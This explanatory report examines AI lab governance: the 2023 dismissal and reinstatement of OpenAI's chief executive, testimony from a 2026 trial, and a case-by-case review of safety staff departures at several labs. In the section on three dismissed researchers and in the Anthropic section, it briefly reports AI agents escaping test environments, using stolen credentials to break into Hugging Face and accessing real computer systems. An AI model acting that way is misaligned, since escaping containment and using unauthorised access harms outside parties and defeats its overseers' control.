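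| Anthropic | The company's board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors; shareholders elect three, and the founders have 50.1% of that vote | Amazon and Google |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive and board | Alphabet's shareholders; Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half the votes | Alphabet's other shareholders |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, for the head of the AI lab; Meta's board, for Zuckerberg himself | Zuckerberg, who has most of the votes | Meta's other shareholders |
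| xAI | SpaceX's board | Musk, who controls SpaceX | SpaceX's other investors |

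## Why could OpenAI's board not keep its chief executive out in 2023?

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, and no court or shareholder overruled them after they dismissed him on November 17, 2023. They agreed to reinstate him four days later because nearly all the staff were threatening to leave, Microsoft had offered those staff jobs, and the directors would not explain what Altman had done. They said they no longer trusted him. Their distrust was partly about what he had told them about safety reviews, but there is little evidence that they dismissed him to stop a particular project they thought dangerous.

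### What the directors say they had learned

OpenAI had six directors that November. Three worked there: Altman, Greg Brockman (president and chairman), and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner, and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. A majority of six is four, so Altman's opponents needed Sutskever and all three independent directors.

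Toner later testified that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). In an interview covered by Fortune (2024), she said he had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright.

Her best-known example is that the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT, in November 2022, from Twitter. Altman replied that he had discussed release plans with the board and that nobody expected ChatGPT to matter much. The model behind it had been available to programmers for eight months. According to *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The same essay points out that nobody has shown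 that Altman broke a rule the board had set. But Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. (Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was hardly a neutral witness in his lawsuit.)

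The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned OpenAI's $175 million Startup Fund. OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name to get started quickly and he had no financial interest in it. He gave up ownership in 2024.

The most important example for safety involves GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an account by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

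Altman has said that he "very significantly" disagrees with Toner's recollection of events, without answering each point. He might have misremembered the approvals or received bad information himself. Either way, directors cannot supervise safety properly if they cannot rely on their chief executive to tell them whether a review took place, and OpenAI's directors had few other ways of finding out.

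In October 2023, Toner published a paper that criticized OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Altman wanted her off the board. According to press reports, he told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner to go, a claim McCauley called "absolutely false". Toner says the directors were already talking seriously about dismissing him. If an ally of Altman's had taken her seat, the board would have split three to three over his dismissal.

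### The evidence from Sutskever and Murati

Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 that he had been waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). His opportunity came in 2023, when three directors left and the board did not replace them.

The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He also wrote a second memo, which criticized Brockman.

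Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. In September 2022, she had complained to Altman in a memo, quoted in The Standard, that "constant panic" about projects and goals was causing chaos. She added that OpenAI talked about focus but was trying to do everything at once and in a hurry.

Sutskever's memo also covered GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Murati has testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided this model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board, according to AInauten's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

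OpenAI's lawyer showed that Sutskever had checked little of the memo. Asked why he had not spoken to the people named in it, Sutskever answered, "It didn't occur to me." He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and he did not know whether the safety board had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo or whether Altman had wanted it to. The memo also said that Y Combinator, a start-up investor that Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behavior. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive.

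He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several of these people, but he did not know whether they had. Looking back, he said that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

The allegations may still be true. Murati, who had been there, later repeated several of them under oath. But the directors were about to dismiss the industry's best-known chief executive and would have struggled to answer detailed questions about why.

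### November 17 to 21, day by day

According to Hagey, the directors voted on Thursday, November 16. On Friday they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for them to do their job (OpenAI, 2023). They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but expected Brockman to stay as an employee. He quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed reports that three more people had left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

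The executives wanted to know what Altman had lied about. At one meeting, Murati and others said the whole executive team would quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. Sutskever described another exchange, in which executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

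She had a point in principle, because a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity may have to accept the end of its company. Sutskever agreed that this could be right in extreme circumstances, though not in these. But it was a disastrous thing to say to executives whose colleagues were deciding whether to stay.

On Saturday or Sunday, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had suggested it. He remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei in which Anthropic's representatives were enthusiastic but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as more supportive, Toner most of all. OpenAI's lawyer brought up Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, the funder whose leader had married Daniela Amodei. Sutskever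 said nothing in his answers to suggest that Open Philanthropy played any part in the dismissal.

Altman and the directors spent the weekend negotiating over his return. The talks broke down on Sunday night, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research division at Microsoft. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that by Monday afternoon, more than 95% of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman came back. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier.

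On Tuesday, November 21, the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. They could legally have refused, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the board's four remaining votes after Sutskever changed sides.

### Why the votes were not enough

Researchers who quit in protest normally have to look for work, and the group soon scatters. Microsoft's offer meant that OpenAI's researchers could resign and stay together under the same boss, at a company that already owned the computers OpenAI used and had a license to its technology.

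The offer also undermined the directors' reasons for holding out. If they had kept Altman out and the staff had followed him, he would have been building the same kind of AI at an ordinary shareholder-owned company, where OpenAI's nonprofit board had no authority. The directors would have kept control of OpenAI's name and charter, but perhaps only one in twenty of its employees. Even a director who cared only about safety might have preferred to negotiate.

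Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's return. He said Microsoft wanted clarity from the board and was preparing to hire OpenAI's people if it had to, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. A lawyer for Musk argued that Nadella had been instrumental in reinstating Altman and choosing the new board. Even if Nadella's account is right, his offer of jobs gave the staff somewhere to go, and the directors could see that. This is the clearest example among the AI labs of a funder that had no vote but still affected who was in charge.

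Other investors pressed for Altman's return, and some considered suing. They had weak legal grounds, because OpenAI had warned them in writing that its mission came before their profits. But the company would soon need more money, and it was unlikely to get much from people who thought its directors had just destroyed their investment.

Employees also had money at stake. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Suppose an employee planned to sell shares worth $2 million and thought the sale had a 90% chance of going ahead if Altman returned, but only a 20% chance if he didn't. Altman's return would raise that employee's expected proceeds by $1.4 million, whether or not he had been honest with his directors. OpenAI had arranged for the independent directors to own no shares so that money would not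 influence them. This also meant that they had no savings of their own at risk when they made a decision that endangered other people's.

Employees had reasons to sign the letter besides confidence in Altman, so the 95% who signed are not a reliable measure of his support. Signing became safer with every new name, since OpenAI could hardly dismiss nearly everyone, and the few who refused would have stood out. Employees also had reason to fear for their jobs. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been an "evil coup".

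The signers had different reasons. Murati and Sutskever signed even though they had supplied the evidence against Altman. Murati testified that he had created chaos and had not always been honest, but that she wanted him to stay because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever said he signed to save the company. Some employees simply trusted Altman. Joshua Achiam, the safety researcher who had once argued with Musk, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings.

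The directors made this worse by saying so little. Staff heard a lot from Altman's supporters but almost nothing from the board beyond the phrase "not consistently candid", which could have meant anything from a crime to a minor omission.

Sutskever's testimony makes the directors' silence easier to understand. A full explanation would have revealed that much of the evidence came from Murati, who was running the company and demanding to know the board's reasons. Publicly accusing the chief executive of lying, based largely on claims that nobody had checked, might also have led to a lawsuit. These motives are guesses, and the directors may just have failed to prepare. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced.

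It is hard to know whether a better explanation would have saved the decision. Murati knew more about the allegations than almost anyone, and she still wanted Altman back. But other employees might have been less sure about following him to Microsoft if they had known that the chief technology officer and the chief scientist both thought he misled people.

Altman has described the result fairly accurately. In a podcast remark quoted by California Insider, he said the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure". At the trial he said that, technically, the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors.

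### The new directors and the WilmerHale review

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Fortune (2023) reported that Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, would lead the new board, and that Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, would join it. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat. The old directors won some concessions in return for reinstating Altman. He and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Taylor and Summers, whom the outgoing directors had asked to serve, commissioned an outside investigation.

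OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a short summary of the findings but not the full report. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the previous board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors and customers.

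The summary also says that the directors acted too quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they did not expect to destabilize the company. It says they acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether dismissing him was a good idea.

The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman became a director again. The board also added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI described the three as experienced in leading global organizations and dealing with regulators. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that she worried after Altman's return because the new directors did not have the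 same kind of safety experience as those they replaced. The board also set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and tightened its rules on conflicts of interest.

Altman acknowledged that he could have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care", according to Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024). Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

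### Was it about safety?

Many people assumed in November 2023 that the directors had dismissed Altman because he was developing AI too fast, and they had some reason to. Sutskever reportedly told employees that the dismissal was necessary to protect OpenAI's mission (mjtsai, 2023). The three directors who later lost their seats were all known to worry about the dangers of AI. Toner and McCauley (2024) encouraged this reading in an essay for *The Economist*, *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, where they concluded from their time at OpenAI that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

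Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that the review had found otherwise. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that, after six months of almost daily contact with the company, they also described their experience of Altman as very positive. But he had an obvious reason to be open with them, since the previous board had dismissed him for not being open.

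The evidence suggests that the four directors voted to remove Altman because they had lost trust in him. In their announcement, they questioned his candor. Shear, whom they had just hired, wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner's testimony was about honesty and oversight, and Sutskever's main complaint was that Altman lied to his executives and set them against one another. None of the four has said they acted to block a particular model.

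But trust and safety were connected, because the directors said they could not trust what Altman told them about safety reviews, among other things. Toner said this had made it practically impossible to know how well those reviews worked. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Even if every plane landed safely, an airline's directors would have a safety problem if their chief executive misreported which planes had passed inspection.

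WilmerHale's finding is compatible with this, because directors can lose trust in someone over safety information without believing that any product is unsafe. The published summary does not say what caused the loss of trust or whether it was justified. The board that wrote it had just decided to keep Altman, so it had little reason to include details that would embarrass him. The full report might show that the two accounts agree on most of the facts.

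The directors allege that reviews did not happen and that Altman misdescribed them. Skipping a review is a bad sign, but calling him a risk-taker would require evidence that he went ahead despite documented warnings of harm. The case therefore does not clearly show a board dismissing a risk-taker, and it does not show a board replacing a cautious leader with one. The people who lost their positions for good were three of the four directors who had challenged him.

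### What the 2026 trial added

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. He also wanted the court to remove Altman. At the trial in spring 2026, much of the testimony was about whether Altman told the truth. Musk's lawyer listed eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said Altman misled or lied to people. Altman answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

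Several of these witnesses had something to gain from damaging OpenAI. Musk owned a competing lab, and Murati and Sutskever had each founded an AI company. Sutskever's testimony is harder to dismiss, because he had more to lose than to gain by telling the court that OpenAI's chief executive was a liar. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

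Taylor testified in Altman's defense. Documents showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that did business with OpenAI, and Taylor said Altman had been forthright about these conflicts of interest. Altman said he generally stayed out of decisions where he had a conflict. Taylor's testimony is useful evidence about how Altman treated the new board, but Taylor was not on the old board when Altman allegedly misled it.

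David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's directors could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely said that it didn't need one, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and OpenAI's lawyer objected that he knew nothing about AI. The bigger limitation is that Schizer's opinion rested on an assumption, given to him by Musk's lawyer, that Altman had done this with GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever admitted knowing about that episode only at second hand.

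On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, as Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The jury therefore did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, let alone whether Altman had lied to his directors or whether they were right to fire him.

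## Have cautious leaders at AI labs been replaced by risk-takers?

No publicly known departure from a frontier AI lab clearly shows a funder or board replacing a cautious leader with a risk-taker. Most of the safety leaders who left OpenAI resigned, some because they thought the company was not careful enough. OpenAI has also dismissed safety staff and repeatedly merged or closed safety teams. As far as outsiders can tell, its executives made those decisions. Most of the people who took over have no public record of going ahead despite documented warnings.

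A case fits the claim only if a leader with a record of caution lost their post, a risk-taker replaced them, and a funder or board played a documented part. Some safety leaders may have been more cautious than anyone can show, because quietly persuading colleagues to delay a model by a month leaves no public trace.

### The people who left to found Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until he resigned in December 2020 to start Anthropic with several colleagues. He had some record of caution. In 2019, when he was research director, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. But he also led the work on GPT-3, and OpenAI began selling access to it in 2020.

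There is no sign that anyone pushed Amodei out of OpenAI. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, but he said in a 2024 podcast interview that the deal was not why he left. He described a disagreement about how to sell AI, not whether to sell it.

Mira Murati took over research, along with products and partnerships. Giving one executive all three jobs may have brought research closer to sales. But Murati had no record of ignoring safety warnings, and three years later she supplied much of the evidence against Altman.

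### Sutskever, Leike and Brundage

Ilya Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he voted to dismiss Sam Altman. He had lost his board seat when Altman returned, and he may have felt he had no future there. He later testified that he left because he had an idea better suited to a new company.

His successor as chief scientist was Jakub Pachocki, who had quit in November 2023 after the board dismissed Altman. OpenAI therefore replaced one of Altman's opponents with one of his supporters, but that does not make Pachocki a risk-taker. In their 2026 letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, quote him with approval. He had said he wanted to "prevent a race into unmonitorable architectures", meaning AI designs whose reasoning people cannot check.

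Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned the same week he did. The team looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. He also said his team had struggled to get enough computing power, although OpenAI had promised the work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023. If OpenAI broke that promise, it weakened safety research by limiting its resources, without removing anyone.

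OpenAI then closed the Superalignment team and moved its remaining staff to other research groups. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, took over the work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Like Leike, he is not known as a risk-taker. In August he left for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined.

According to another Fortune article (2024), Altman's direct role in these exits was unclear, but it was hard to imagine that his leadership had nothing to do with them. His leadership probably did play a part, since Leike said he was leaving over disagreements with the leadership, but this doesn't show that Altman wanted him to go.

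Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024, and the company disbanded his team. He wrote that his research would be "more impactful externally", according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if it did not restructure. Only the timing supports the connection some observers made between the funding and his resignation, and OpenAI offered to help with his work after he left. As an adviser, Brundage could not stop a release himself, and nobody took over his post.

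### The safety teams OpenAI reorganized in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team after about sixteen months. Its leader, the researcher Joshua Achiam, had argued with Musk about racing to build AGI. Achiam moved to a new position, "chief futurist", and left in July.

The same month, the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who opposed letting ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO, a radio station relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report. Her case fits the claim better than most, because she objected to a product and lost her job. But there is no public proof that OpenAI dismissed her for objecting, or that the board or an investor took part.

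Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned that week over OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reported that she did not expect the company to keep its promises about the advertisements, because its business "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Her complaint is about how OpenAI earns money, and it would apply whoever was in charge.

In July, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change in a memo. Safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, and by August OpenAI was calling her its head of safety.

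Heidecke joined in 2021 and had held the post since 2024. His work included testing models for dangerous capabilities, but no public account shows him delaying or stopping a release. It is also unclear whether he left because of the merger. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes his exit as part of a wider leadership change.

His successors do not look like risk-takers either. Before joining OpenAI, Glaese led the development of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained to follow safety rules. Someone with that background may still make reckless decisions, but OpenAI gave responsibility for safety to someone who had worked on it before.

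OpenAI's explanation is that it now builds safety work into the development of its models. A good argument for this is that safety researchers who work alongside developers can find a problem before a model is finished. They are also less likely to be absent from important decisions, as NASA's safety staff were on the night before Challenger's launch. But they may find it harder to insist on a delay if their own vice president is responsible for the research being delayed. For this reason, the Columbia investigators wanted NASA's technical authority to have no responsibility for schedules. OpenAI could have involved safety staff earlier and still let them report to someone outside research.

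### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed safeguards. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Its head, Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic earlier that year, moved to a new role.

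OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. Constantin (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI preparedness team* and admits that the publication should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now look after particular dangers and that nobody seems to have lost a job, but they disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. It matters more whether anyone assesses the dangers together, because a model that is fairly good at both hacking and biology might be more dangerous than separate tests suggest. Constantin argues that no single team can now do this. Jain could do so if she has the time and the authority to act on what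 she finds.

OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before a public share sale. If so, future investors may have influenced the safety organization without asking for anything. This is the closest thing to evidence that a funder played a part in OpenAI's reorganizations, but it comes from a disputed report. It also concerns how the company organized its staff, and there is no sign that investors wanted Scandinaro gone.

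### Three researchers lose their jobs

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI let two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of the incident. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, published a detailed report in late August.

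News broke on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang helped lead a program that wrote safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

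The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak said the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
- Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.
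- Wang said the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

All three denied leaking information for a September article about a technique behind Astra, OpenAI's latest model. They said the article had undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits.

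OpenAI told NPR that each of the fired employees had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with METR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Some evidence supports that statement. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which means slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a public petition for it, so OpenAI had a list of names if it had wanted to dismiss everyone who wanted to slow down. But a company could silence critics without dismissing all 394, because dismissing three might be enough to frighten the others.

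The public cannot tell who is right without knowing what information they shared and what the rules said at the time. Achiam, who had left by then, made a similar point in a post quoted in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (2026). He did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal technical secrets, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. An independent lawyer could read the messages to METR and report on them without publishing any secrets.

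There is also no evidence that OpenAI's board ordered the dismissals. As part of his work on limits, Balesni talked with board members and senior executives, and he understood that they were supportive. The letter mentions a rumor about a shared "board-level memo". The three say the rumor rests on a mistaken assumption, and OpenAI never raised it with them.

None of the three headed OpenAI's safety work, so their dismissal is better evidence of its safety culture than of who leads it. Even if they broke the rules, a sudden and unexplained dismissal can discourage their colleagues from speaking to outsiders, as the threats at Los Alamos may have done. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. OpenAI replied that it was still committed to using outside evaluators, NPR reported.

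### David Robinson's resignation

On October 3 David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI, published an essay in *The Atlantic* saying the company's "culture is broken". Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling models with dangerous capabilities.

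Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's method of releasing products, finding problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as AI became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He thought AI companies needed the kind of rigor found at nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

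Robinson's criticism carries weight because he helped write the rules and still concluded that rules were not the main problem. OpenAI could answer that it learns things from real use that no test would reveal. That is a good defense when the failures are small enough to repair, but it weakens as the possible harm grows. Robinson chose to leave, and his departure has no reported connection to the three dismissals or to any funder.

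### Departures from Anthropic

Anthropic, which many people regard as the more cautious company, lost the leader of its safeguards research when Mrinank Sharma resigned in February 2026. He did not say exactly why, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). That could refer to a serious compromise on safety or to the ordinary frustrations of working at a large company.

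Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that both companies had announced over the summer that their models broke out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted.

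Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His complaint was therefore mostly about competition, which a different chief executive might not be able to escape either.

He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. This makes greed an unlikely motive, although he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He also had less opportunity than Robinson to see how Anthropic made difficult decisions.

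Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger was still in his post at the time. It is a good sign that a senior employee could say this openly, though what he said was not reassuring. Amodei has been chief executive since Anthropic was founded, so the company has never replaced its top leader.

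### Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

Meta is the clearest case of an owner changing who led an AI lab. Mark Zuckerberg put Alexandr Wang in charge of the company's new lab in 2025, and Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, left later that year to start his own company. But LeCun was hardly cautious about AI risk. He had long dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and he complained in 2022 when criticism led Meta to withdraw Galactica, a science chatbot that made up false information.

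Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's older research lab, is a better candidate for a cautious leader replaced by a risk-taker. In 2023 Meta announced a model that could imitate people's voices but withheld it because of the risk of misuse. But she resigned before Wang arrived, and there is no sign that anyone forced her out. Wang had no public record of overriding documented warnings about a dangerous model.

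Half of xAI's founders had left by February 2026. Two of them, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, posted friendly farewells that month, while Musk suggested that their departure was his decision, according to Tech Brew. Neither mentioned a dispute over safety. Another founder, Igor Babuschkin, had left in 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. Musk remained in charge of xAI throughout.

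Google DeepMind has also kept the same leader, Demis Hassabis. Mills reports that several AI researchers have resigned over safety, particularly from Google, but gives no details of who decided what. Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known person to leave Google over the dangers of AI, resigned in 2023 to speak freely, and said the company had acted responsibly.

### Other explanations for the departures

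The loss of a safety leader is weaker evidence of hostility to safety if executives in every department are leaving. By one count, OpenAI lost twelve executives in 2026, including Brad Lightcap and Fidji Simo, who worked mainly on business and products. *OpenAI's Executive Exodus and the Organizational Cost of Safety Culture Failure* (2026), which takes the count from Business Insider, treats the exits as a symptom of a poor safety culture. They could equally mean that OpenAI is an exhausting place to work, or that executives who have become rich no longer need their jobs.

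Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. High turnover could explain this, but so could fast growth. If a company grew from 400 to 5,000 people without losing anyone, the original 400 would all be in the longest-serving 8%.

Some people also left because they had better offers. At least seven researchers left OpenAI for Meta's new lab in the summer of 2025. Sutskever and Murati started companies, and Leike and Schulman joined a competitor. People with serious objections about safety can also leave more easily if someone else will pay them to work on it. Some of Robinson's critics joked that employees discover their conscience only after making enough money. Coxon is a counterexample, and critics who are wealthy may still be right.

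Resignations are also much more visible than decisions to stay. Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, introduced Robinson as the latest of several people to quit over safety, but broadcasters don't interview every researcher who stays. Suppose a lab has 200 safety staff and 15% leave each year for various reasons. If one in ten of those 30 publishes a warning, the public will see three warnings a year and hear little from the 170 who stayed. To find out whether safety staff leave unusually often, researchers would need to compare their departure rate with that of other employees at the same lab.

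Even so, a lab can become less cautious without anyone intending it if its most worried people keep resigning. Leike's move to Anthropic may have made OpenAI less careful and Anthropic more so, while Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. A lab whose critics resign may end up much like one that fires them, but its board would have to address why people leave, and choosing a different leader might not be enough.

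### How many cases fit the claim

The table groups some people who left together or in similar circumstances. "Partly" means that someone who had raised concerns or worked to limit dangerous development was dismissed, but the rest of the claim lacks evidence.

| Case | What happened, and who decided | Who took over | Documented part of a funder or board | Fits the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI, 2020–21 | They resigned | Murati, for research | None; Amodei denies that the Microsoft deal was the reason | No |
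| Sutskever, OpenAI, 2024 | He resigned | Pachocki | He had lost his board seat when Altman returned | No |
| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | He resigned; OpenAI closed his team | Schulman | None | No |
| Brundage, OpenAI, 2024 | He resigned; OpenAI closed his team | Nobody | None | No |
| Safety executive, OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI dismissed her | Unknown | None | Partly |
| Achiam, OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI closed his team and moved him; he left later | Nobody | None | No |
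| Heidecke, OpenAI, 2026 | He left as OpenAI merged safety with research | Jain, under Glaese | None | No |
| Scandinaro, OpenAI, 2026 | He moved to a new role as OpenAI divided up the work | Several senior staff, under Jain | A disputed report links the change to the share sale | No |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI dismissed them | Unknown | None | Partly |
| Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | He resigned | Unknown | None | No |
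| Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | He resigned | Unknown | None | No |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | He resigned | Unknown | None | No |
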